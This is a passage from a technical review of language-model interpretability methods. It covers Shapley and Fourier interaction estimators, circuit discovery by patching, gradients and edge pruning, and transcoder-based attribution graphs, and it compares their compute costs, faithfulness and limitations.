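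The software goes through the leaves, the end points that hold a tree's predictions. A masked sample reaches a leaf only if certain variables are visible and certain others are masked, so the leaf can contribute only to interactions among the variables on the path to it. A formula gives the size of each contribution. The time to compute one interaction grows in proportion to the size of the tree. Extracting Fourier coefficients can take up to 4ᵈ operations for a tree of depth d, or about a million at depth 10, so Thies and colleagues argue that ProxySPEX has to truncate its trees and loses accuracy as a result.

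ProxySHAP can also add a correction based on the trees' remaining errors. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 variables. On image-text pairs with about 60–72 variables, it made the calculation roughly ten times slower without improving the result.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors, often by orders of magnitude, than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method that lists all interactions. Many of the explained models were made of trees, which may favour a tree-based method. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other models, including image and language transformers. For ordinary neural networks, exact scores to compare against are available only up to about 25 variables. Most of the results on larger inputs come from functions whose structure provides a shortcut to the exact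 scores, so they don't establish how accurate ProxySHAP's estimates are for a long prompt.

### When the assumptions fail

If interactions are dense, a short list of them can't describe the output. If 10,000 Fourier coefficients each accounted for an equal share of the variance, even a perfect method that kept 200 of them would have an R² of only 0.02. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. Real language tasks are less extreme, but on DROP, SPEX had an R² of 0.48 to 0.67, which leaves about a third to a half of the variance unexplained.

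High-order interactions create a different problem, because random masks rarely trigger them. An AND interaction among ten words is active in only about one of 1,024 random masks. Suppose this interaction and a single word elsewhere in the prompt each add 4 to the output. They contribute equally on the full prompt, but the single word contributes about 256 times as much to the variance across random masks. A surrogate could miss the ten-word interaction and still have an R² close to 1. High faithfulness on random masks is therefore poor evidence that high-order interactions are absent.

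Trees also perform poorly when interactions aren't hierarchical. Butler and colleagues tested them on functions built from ten random sets of five variables, where each set has a single Fourier coefficient and its subsets have none. Each set's contribution to the output depends on whether an odd or even number of its variables are visible. The trees performed poorly because splitting on one variable in a set improves the prediction only after the tree has split on the other four, which leaves little basis for choosing the first split. SPEX suits such functions better, because its decoder doesn't need the smaller sets to have strong coefficients.

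### From half-masked text to the full prompt

SPEX and ProxySPEX learn mostly from text with about half its words missing, and their R² is measured on similar text. But a user wants to know why the model gave its answer to the full prompt, and the model may behave very differently when half the words are missing.

In the earlier example of ten redundant words, every Fourier coefficient except the average is 1/1,024 in size. A method that keeps only large coefficients would therefore approximate the output as a constant and miss the effect of masking all ten words.

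The removal test gives more direct evidence about the full prompt. The researcher uses the surrogate to choose a few variables whose removal should change the output most, masks only those, and measures the actual change. On DROP and HotpotQA inputs of 32–63 variables, masking the variables chosen with SPEX changed the output more than masking those chosen with any other method. With 8 × n × log₂(n) runs, the variables chosen with ProxySPEX had over 20% more influence than those chosen with methods that score single variables, whereas SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews. These results suggest that the surrogates capture something about the full prompt, but the test measures the combined effect of the chosen variables rather than the size of each interaction.

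Rewriting the prompt is another check. The altered trolley problem described in the previous section ends with an irrelevant remark about not having stretched. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the problem, SPEX assigned many words in that sentence a negative effect on the correct answer, and removing the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. For GPT-4o mini, Butler and colleagues report in their blog post that replacing "trolley" with a synonym had little effect, but replacing all four words in the strongest interaction nearly eliminated the wrong answers.

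A researcher can also run more prompts with only a few variables hidden. ProxySHAP usually makes every number of visible variables equally likely, so with 100 variables about 11% of its runs leave at least 90 visible. Another 11% leave at most ten visible, and the researcher learns little about the full prompt from those. ProxySPEX could train its trees on masks that hide only a few variables, although high-order combinations of redundant words would remain hard to find. SPEX is less flexible because its decoder depends on the particular pattern of masks.

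## Circuit discovery by patching and by gradients

Searching for a circuit is also a combinatorial problem. A circuit is a subset of the edges in the model's computational graph, so a model with E edges has 2ᴱ possible circuits. Researchers usually count the edges into each attention head's query, key and value inputs separately. The query and key determine which earlier positions the head reads, and the value determines what it copies from them.

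*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small this way and 1,592,881 in Llama-3-8B, which has the same dimensions as the running example. The number of possible circuits in Llama-3-8B has about 480,000 digits, whereas the number of masked samples for a 1,000-token prompt has 302. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour is NP-hard, so practical methods instead find a reasonably small one by testing, scoring or gradually adjusting individual edges.

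### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues used on GPT-2 Small, patches edges instead of whole components. Patching the edge from a head in layer 2 to an MLP in layer 30 gives that MLP the head's output from the corrupted prompt, while every other component still receives the head's normal output. The algorithm works as follows:

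1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Start with the full graph and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, patch one incoming edge, run the model on the clean prompt, and measure how far its next-token probabilities are from those of the full model.
4. If patching the edge increased this distance by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge patched, which removes it from the circuit. Otherwise, restore it.
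5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other edge.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. With a threshold of 0.01, an edge is dropped if removing it raises the divergence from 0.050 to 0.053, and kept if removing it raises the divergence to 0.090. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase, which can become large after thousands of removals.

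In the running example, ACDC takes up to 1.59 million runs for one pair of prompts, or about 18 hours on one GPU. Because the search goes backwards, the activations before the current node are still unmodified, and software that reuses them could cut the computation to about a third. Finding a circuit for a general behaviour requires many pairs. With 200 pairs, the search would take about 150 days, or 50 days if the software reuses activations.

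Wu and Barez timed ACDC on a standard test task called indirect object identification (IOI). In one example, Amy and Laura get a snack, and the model should complete "Laura decided to give it to" with "Amy". In the corrupted prompt, "Nicholas" replaces the second "Laura". For one such sentence in GPT-2 Large, ACDC took about five hours, while the gradient methods described below took less than 10 seconds.

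GPT-2 Large has about 810,000 edges by the same counting rule, so ACDC took roughly 0.02 seconds per edge. The arithmetic for such a short sentence should take less than a millisecond, so most of this time was probably software overhead. Better software can therefore speed up ACDC a lot on short prompts, but it helps less on a prompt of 1,000 tokens, where the arithmetic alone takes longer than 0.02 seconds.

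Testing every edge doesn't guarantee a good circuit. On a task where the model completes a year, researchers had already found by hand all 68 edges that ACDC kept. But on other tasks, Conmy and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts and the output measure, and in one case on the order in which ACDC tested the edges. ACDC also tended to miss "negative" heads, which make the correct answer less likely. Removing such a head improves the task score, so a search that keeps only what is needed to preserve that score can discard it.

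### Scoring every edge with one backward pass

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all these patches from a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derive it from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by the straight line that touches it at one point. If e is the signal that an edge carries and L is the output number under study, then

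L(with e_corrupted) ≈ L(with e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · gradient of L with respect to e.

The last term is the edge's score. Suppose a signal is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The estimated effect of patching the edge is then −2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.9.

One backward pass is enough because each input to a component is the sum of the signals that reach it. The same tiny change in any of these signals has the same effect, so all the edges into that input share one gradient. The running example has 1,057 sending components and 3,105 receiving inputs. The two forward passes give the change in each sender's output between the prompts, and the backward pass gives the gradient at each receiving input. An edge's score is the product of its sender's change and its receiver's gradient, summed over all token positions.

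In a large model with a width of 4,096, these multiplications take 13 trillion operations to score 1.59 million edges at 1,000 positions, or 0.8 forward-pass equivalents. This brings EAP's total to about 3.8 forward-pass equivalents, or 0.16 seconds. Scoring whole components takes far fewer multiplications, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it needs only one line of code.

Syed and colleagues say that the number of runs in ACDC grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This overstates the difference between the methods, because ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

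### Poor estimates, useful rankings

Syed and colleagues checked the approximation by comparing EAP scores with the measured effects of patching the same edges in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The scores agreed only weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and overstated them roughly twofold. When the researchers moved an edge's signal gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the change in the output flattened out, so EAP's linear approximation overestimated it.

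EAP nevertheless did better than ACDC at recovering circuits found by hand. Syed and colleagues measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random edge in the circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. EAP had the best result on two of three tasks. A ranking can be good even if the estimates are poor, as long as important edges tend to score higher than unimportant ones. But the hand-found circuits may omit important edges or include irrelevant ones.

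EAP can't use the KL divergence as its metric. The divergence is at its minimum of 0 in the unmodified model, so its gradient there is also zero and every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues instead used metrics such as the difference in score between the right and wrong answers.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, an older method for scoring inputs. Instead of one gradient at the clean prompt, EAP-IG uses the average of several gradients between the two prompts. The software blends the token embeddings of the prompts in m steps, for example 5% clean and 95% corrupted, then 10% and 90%, and runs the model forwards and backwards on each blend. The score of an edge is

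(e_corrupted − e_clean) · (sum of the m gradients ÷ m).

A gradient that is zero at the clean prompt is usually not zero at the blends, so EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes EAP-IG's running time as much like EAP's. Like EAP, EAP-IG needs no separate run for each edge, but its running time grows with the number of steps. Wu and Barez timed EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B with exam questions. Finding and testing a circuit took 4.3 seconds with 5 steps, 9.5 seconds with 20 and 237.5 seconds with 1,000. In the running example, 20 steps take about 43 forward-pass equivalents, or 1.7 seconds.

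EAP-IG has become the usual choice. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the version that blends inputs had the best average performance on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit discovery and related methods, and that other gradient methods remained competitive. The two 2026 corrections described in the first section also improve on plain attribution patching.

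### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning treats circuit discovery as a training problem. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, leave the model's weights unchanged and give every edge a mask value z between 0 and 1. A component then receives

sum over its incoming edges of z × (current signal) + (1 − z) × (corrupted signal).

A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 patches it. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence from the full model small, while a penalty reduces the number of remaining edges towards a target. During training, the software draws each mask from a distribution that runs from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips it to between 0 and 1, so many masks are exactly 0 or 1. After training, it rounds the masks to get the circuit.

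Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on sentences from the IOI task, using GPT-2 Small and one H100 GPU. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges.

| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 seconds | 0.92 | not feasible | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 12,260 seconds | 3.78 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 seconds | 0.25 | 3,042 seconds | 0.20 |

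Choosing at random between the two names in the sentence would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only the edge-pruning circuit did better than guessing. EAP did by far the worst, although it had ranked the edges of hand-found circuits well in the earlier tests. Those tests measured agreement with a known circuit, whereas divergence measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output, which a few missing edges can affect much more.

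EAP takes longer with more examples because it needs a gradient for each one. Edge pruning uses a fixed number of training steps, so its running time hardly changes. With 100,000 examples, edge pruning was about four times as fast as EAP.

Edge pruning also works on larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, to find circuits that evaluate Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt contained only an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges had an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt also contained worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges had an accuracy of 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges.

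This experiment used 32 H100 GPUs, partly because edge pruning needs a lot of memory. It has to store each component's output separately because each receiver mixes the outputs differently, whereas an ordinary transformer just adds them to the residual stream. In the running example, the separate clean and corrupted outputs take about 17 gigabytes per prompt.

### Combining methods

A hybrid method removes most edges with gradients and applies a slower method to the rest. Syed and colleagues ran EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. This combination recovered the known circuit for the documentation task better than EAP alone.

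In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) run EAP first and then edge pruning. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, EAP alone took 4 seconds, edge pruning alone took 2,921 seconds and the hybrid took 1,579 seconds. The hybrid circuit was about as faithful as the one from edge pruning alone, with a KL divergence of 0.188 compared with 0.190.

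The threshold for the gradient step has to be low. The IOI circuit contains heads that stop later heads from selecting the wrong name. EAP gives these heads low individual scores, so it drops some of them when it keeps only a small circuit. Gu and colleagues preserved them by using EAP only to remove the edges with the lowest scores. They tested only one task and one small model, so the same threshold may not work for other tasks or models.

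The table shows how much compute the methods would need in the running example. The estimate for edge pruning assumes 96,000 training examples, about as many as Bhaskar and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small, with 1,000 tokens each. Each example needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and mixing the signals adds about as much compute as 2.4 forward passes.

| Method | Forward-pass equivalents | Time on one GPU | Result |
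|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.8 | 0.16 seconds | scores for one prompt pair |
| EAP-IG with 20 steps | 43 | 1.7 seconds | scores for one prompt pair |
| EAP, then ACDC on the top 5% of edges | 80,000 | 54 minutes | circuit for one prompt pair |
| ACDC on all edges | 1.59 million | 18 hours | circuit for one prompt pair |
| Edge pruning | 520,000 | 6 hours | circuit for a whole task |

### Backup components and joint effects

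Some edges have little effect on their own because another component can do the same job. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways components can combine: in an ADDER gate their effects add up, in an AND gate all of them are necessary, and in an OR gate any one of them is enough.

Suppose two components, A and B, each have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows how the output changes in each case and the score each gradient method gives A. The EAP-IG column assumes that A and B both rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the software blends the prompts.

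| Gate | Output | Corrupting A alone | Corrupting both | EAP score of A | EAP-IG score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | A + B | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| AND | A × B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| OR | A + B − A × B | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the OR gate, both components have an EAP score of 0, so EAP drops both and the resulting circuit loses the behaviour. Exact patching would also give scores of 0, because corrupting either component alone changes nothing. ACDC removes A for the same reason, but B then becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works, but which component it contains depends on the order of testing. Edge pruning also tends to keep only one, because it penalises the number of edges.

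EAP-IG gives A and B half of the total effect each in both the AND gate and the OR gate, which is also their Shapley value. The scores therefore show that both components matter, but not whether the effect requires both or either one is enough, just as the Shapley values of words don't show how the words interact.

Chen and colleagues propose running each method with both noising (pasting in corrupted signals) and denoising (pasting in clean ones). Noising finds all the members of AND gates but not of OR gates, denoising does the opposite, and both find ADDER gates. An edge that appears only with noising therefore belongs to an AND gate, and one that appears only with denoising belongs to an OR gate. With EAP, this takes one extra backward pass and a second set of scores, or about 5.6 forward-pass equivalents in total.

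In their experiments, OR gates typically connected several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary. The classification depends on comparable thresholds for the two directions. If one threshold is stricter, an ADDER edge may pass in only one direction and be misclassified as part of an AND or OR gate. Real components can also back each other up partially, which fits none of the three gates exactly.

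### Circuits for a single prompt

Joint effects cause more trouble when a researcher wants to explain one answer instead of a general behaviour. Averaging over many prompts dilutes the scores of edges that matter only by chance on a few of them, which isn't possible with a single prompt. When Wu and Barez limited EAP-IG to 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, a circuit built from the whole IOI dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits built from single sentences recovered less than 50% on average.

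The results were worse on realistic questions. In Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the total, before its circuits for astronomy exam questions did better than randomly chosen edges. Using more blending steps didn't help. Wu and Barez attribute the failure to noisy gradients and to scoring edges individually, which ignores how they work together.

Their remedy is to write nine paraphrases of the question, score the edges on the original and on each paraphrase, build ten circuits, and keep the one that best reproduces the model's output on the original question. They rate each circuit from 0 to 1, where 1 means its output matches the full model's and 0 means it is at least as far off as the output for the corrupted prompt. With 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total), the best circuits averaged about 0.6 on exam questions. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed 200,000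 edges to do as well.

In the running example, this would take about 450 forward-pass equivalents, or 18 seconds. On Llama-3-8B, a model of that size, the best circuits of 5,000 edges averaged about 0.4 on astronomy questions, so they left much of the behaviour unexplained.

Using the same question to choose the best of ten circuits and to measure their quality favours circuits that match by luck. Chance alone doesn't explain the result, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Wu and Barez also tested whether highly rated circuits were more useful. They looked for features related to gender in each circuit and switched them off in GPT-2 Small. This reduced the model's gender bias by an average of 0.81 for features from the best circuits and 0.23 for features from the worst.

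### Measuring interactions among attention heads

Interaction methods can measure the joint effects that single-edge scores miss, with components of the model as the players instead of words in the prompt. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, three layers (96 heads) at a time. Their value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. To mask a head, they set its output to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate.

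The ProxySPEX paper tested 5,000 random sets of heads, which took about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU. It then used the fitted surrogate to choose which heads to keep and measured accuracy on other questions from the same exam. ProxySPEX consistently chose better sets than LASSO, which gives each head one score and ignores interactions. It also beat the best of 5,000 randomly chosen sets. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

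This is good evidence that a list of separate scores misses something important about attention heads. It is weaker evidence about EAP, because Butler and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison. They also replaced the heads' outputs with zeros instead of corrupted activations, and removed about half of the heads in three layers at once. Heads may interact more strongly in a model this damaged than in normal use.

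Applying ProxySPEX to all 1,024 heads on one prompt would take between 20,000 and 82,000 runs, or 14 to 56 minutes in the running example. This is feasible, but EAP needs only the equivalent of a few forward passes. Even at the low end, applying ProxySPEX to the 1.59 million edges would take about 66 million runs, or a month on one GPU.

Bouchaffra looked for higher-order interactions among heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. Every triple dividend was negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy, meaning that three heads together provide less information than their pairwise relationships suggest. But the value function is the entropy, a measure of variety, of the positions that the heads attend to most, and doesn't involve the model's output. Two heads can attend to the same positions and still affect the output differently.

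The sample size may also explain the numbers. With 500 examples, the entropy can't exceed ln 500, or 6.215, and it reaches this limit when every example produces a different attention pattern. In that case, the pair dividend of any two heads is also 6.215, even if the heads are unrelated. Bouchaffra reports almost exactly this value for nearly every pair in the first layer of BERT. The same calculation gives negative values for triples, so those values are little evidence that the heads are redundant.

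Removing heads gives a more direct test. When Bouchaffra removed the lowest-scoring 20% of the heads in GPT-2, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing 20% of the heads at random raised it to about 38. For removals of up to about 12%, random choices sometimes did better than the scores. The scores use only single heads and pairs, so the test doesn't show whether triples matter.

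### Different inputs give different circuits

Researchers sometimes conclude that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of input because a search returns different circuits for them. Makou and colleagues tested this inference with a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control group. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five groups in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

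Circuits for different frequency bands contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the circuits were less specialised than these differences suggest. Edges found only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. The edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within the same band also returned different circuits that worked equally well.

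Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC selects one of many interchangeable circuits, and that small differences between inputs can change which one it finds. One would expect this if the model contains many OR gates. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained six small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The tests correctly identified two mechanisms in these models. The main study didn't examine edges at particular token positions, so the model could still treat rare tokens differently at that level.

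Wu and Barez found similar variation for a single IOI sentence. They compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from the whole task, one from the sentence and five from paraphrases. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven. To look for a stable core, Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most results, but three searches take three times as much computation.

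The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Some tests keep all the outgoing edges of every component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, including many edges that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra edges raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### The corrupted prompt defines the question

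Patching removes only the information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. In the IOI example, both prompts describe two people and a snack, and both should continue with a name. A circuit found with this pair explains how the model chooses between the names, but not how it recognises that a name should come next.

The circuit found for a multiple-choice exam question can depend on how the prompt is changed. Wu and Barez keep the answer options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the circuit has to connect the question to the options. The MIB benchmark instead changes the option labels from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez argue that the circuits found this way contain mostly edges that match an answer to its label, even though the model and the original question are the same.

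Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate the same point with a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because it was compiled from a program. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing the edge's signal with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model, so whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the replacement. Three search methods, including ACDC, failed to recover the circuit when the reference circuit assumed zeros and the search used signals from other prompts. All three recovered it perfectly when the reference and the search used the same replacement.

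The same choices affect circuits that people find by hand. In the original paper, the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance, but Miller and colleagues obtained a median well above 100% when they patched edges instead of whole components. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. The scores also varied widely between individual sentences, so a circuit that matches the model on average can still explain a particular answer poorly.

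For a new prompt, someone therefore has to write a corrupted version that changes the relevant information and as little else as possible. The two versions should also have the same number of tokens, because software usually copies activations position by position. This is easy for IOI sentences, where a program can swap the names, but a user's question has no template. Writing a suitable pair of prompts may take a person several minutes, while gradients can then score 1.59 million edges in a fraction of a second.

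## Attribution graphs built from a trained replacement model

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at its most likely next tokens on a single prompt, with no need for a corrupted prompt. But someone must first train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs, and the graph describes a version of the model in which that network replaces them. The graph's nodes are features, which are finer than whole components and which people can often label with a short phrase such as "Eiffel Tower". A circuit of MLPs or neurons is hard to interpret because an MLP, and usually even a single neuron in it, responds to many unrelated things.

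### Rebuilding the model for one prompt

The second network is a transcoder. For each feature, it takes the dot product of the MLP's input and an encoder vector. If the dot product exceeds a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. The transcoder predicts the MLP's output by adding the decoder vectors of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features, so only a few features are active on any given token.

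A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP at that layer and at every later layer. A CLT is trained once, which takes thousands of GPU-hours for a model about the size of the running example. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

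For a given prompt, the software builds a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and the active features.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the CLT's prediction plus an error term, which is the difference between the real output and the prediction.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each head draws from each earlier position, at their recorded values.
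4. Freeze the normalisation. Each layer divides its input by a measure of the input's size, and the software keeps the recorded divisor.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt because the error terms cancel every mistake in the predictions, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. The freezing makes one feature's effect on another's input linear, so that doubling the first feature's activation doubles its effect.

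### Calculating the edges

The graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, error terms and likely next tokens. A feature that is active at three token positions has three nodes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) include enough next tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

One backward pass gives all the edges into one target node. The software places the target feature's encoder vector at the point where the feature reads the residual stream, and passes it back through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. It doesn't pass it through the MLPs, because the features have taken their place. The result is a gradient g at every earlier layer and position, which measures how strongly a signal written there would affect the target. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

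edge(s → t) = a(s) × sum of d(s, ℓ) · g(t, ℓ) over the layers ℓ from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's,

where a(s) is the source's activation and d(s, ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ.

In an example with invented numbers, a model with a width of 2 receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". An "Eiffel Tower" feature in layer 5 has an activation of 3 at the token "Tower", and a "French city" feature in layer 7 takes its input from the residual stream at the last token.

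| Layer | Decoder vector of "Eiffel Tower" | Gradient at "Tower" | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.32 |
| 6 | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.24 |

The edge weight is 3 × (0.32 + 0.24) = 1.68. Suppose the target also receives 0.40 from a token embedding, −0.50 from another feature and 0.30 from an error node. Its total input is then 1.88, so it is active if its threshold is 1.

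These edges are exact, unlike the estimates from edge attribution patching, because freezing makes the effects linear. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for building these graphs, points out that this holds only for the recorded attention patterns and normalisation.

### The cost of a full graph

Ameisen and colleagues state that the compute needed for a graph grows linearly with the number of active features and that the backward passes account for most of it. Assuming 200 active features per token, the running example has 200,000 feature nodes. If each backward pass counts as one forward-pass equivalent, the graph takes 200,000 forward-pass equivalents, or about 2.2 hours on one GPU. Finding the active features with a CLT of 5 million features, which would have about 20 billion encoder parameters, adds only 2.5 forward-pass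 equivalents.

In principle, the backward passes could take much less computation than this. They skip the MLPs, queries and keys, which hold about 90% of the layers' parameters, and they cover only the layers below the target. Efficient software could therefore cut the total at least tenfold.

The choice of transcoder also affects the size of the graph. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, with 48 features active per token in each layer. That makes 1,632 active features per token, so the graph for a 1,000-token prompt would have about 1.6 million feature nodes.

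The edges form an adjacency matrix with a row for each target and a column for each source. In the running example, the matrix has about 200,000 rows and 233,000 columns. The extra columns are for 32,000 error nodes, one per layer and token, and 1,000 embeddings. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes up 186 gigabytes, more than ten times as much as the model's weights.

### Expanding only the influential nodes

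Most of these nodes barely affect the output, so the software can save computation by calculating edges only into the nodes that matter. For this it needs a measure of influence that includes indirect paths. Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence of every node on every other is

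B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on.

Suppose an output token receives 3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y. Taking absolute values and dividing by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. Half of X's input comes from Y and half from a word's embedding. Half of Y's input comes from the same embedding and half from an error node. Y's influence on the output is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The embedding's influence is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and the remaining 0.31 belongs to the error node. Because the signs are dropped, two effects that cancel out still count as influence.

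The adaptive algorithm uses this measure to build the graph from the output backwards:

1. Calculate the edges into the output tokens.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating the inputs of unexpanded nodes as unknown.
3. Calculate the edges into the most influential unexpanded nodes, with one backward pass for each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph reaches a set number of expanded nodes.

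Hanna and Ameisen limit the graph to 7,500 feature nodes because the rest are unlikely to matter and larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. The table uses this limit for the running example.

| Expanded feature nodes | Forward-pass equivalents | Time on one GPU | Size of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 | 200,000 | 2.2 hours | 186 gigabytes |
| The 7,500 most influential | 7,500 | 5 minutes | 7 gigabytes |

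The limit of 7,500 nodes cuts the computation by a factor of 27, but it comes from work on short prompts. With 200 active features per token, it would cover every feature in a 37-token prompt but less than 4% of those in a 1,000-token prompt.

Published times for short prompts vary widely. Hanna and Ameisen report a few seconds per graph for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Yang and colleagues used the same limit of 7,500 nodes and a model with only 4 billion parameters, but needed 20 minutes on an H100 GPU for a simple question about an image. An image takes up 256 tokens in this model, and at the speed assumed for the running example, the arithmetic would take less than a minute, so software overhead probably accounts for most of the 20 minutes. Some of this overhead may come from moving data. By default, the library of Hanna and colleagues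 keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk and loads them when needed, because transcoders are often much larger than the model itself.

### Pruning

Even a graph of 7,500 nodes is far too large to read. The standard pruning method keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically removes nine in ten nodes and, depending on the length of the prompt, all but one in 500 edges.

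A prompt in which the model completes an acronym illustrates the trade-off. The completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned ones, giving more weight to influential nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

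Pruning takes almost no computation. It requires only the influence on the output tokens, which the software can compute by following the edges back from those tokens one step at a time instead of inverting the whole matrix.

### How much the features capture

The most demanding test runs the CLT in place of the MLPs, without error terms. In this test, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model chose the same top token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. Mistakes in early layers also change the input to later ones in this test, whereas in the graphs the error terms correct each layer.

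The error nodes in a graph show how much the features miss. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the embeddings rather than at error nodes, and it was 0.69 in the invented example above. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the score was 0.61 with a CLT, so 39% of the influence came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The score for the same prompt was 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

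Error nodes can be a much bigger problem on unusual prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled capital letters, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. In their part of a joint review by researchers from several organisations that had reproduced the method, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

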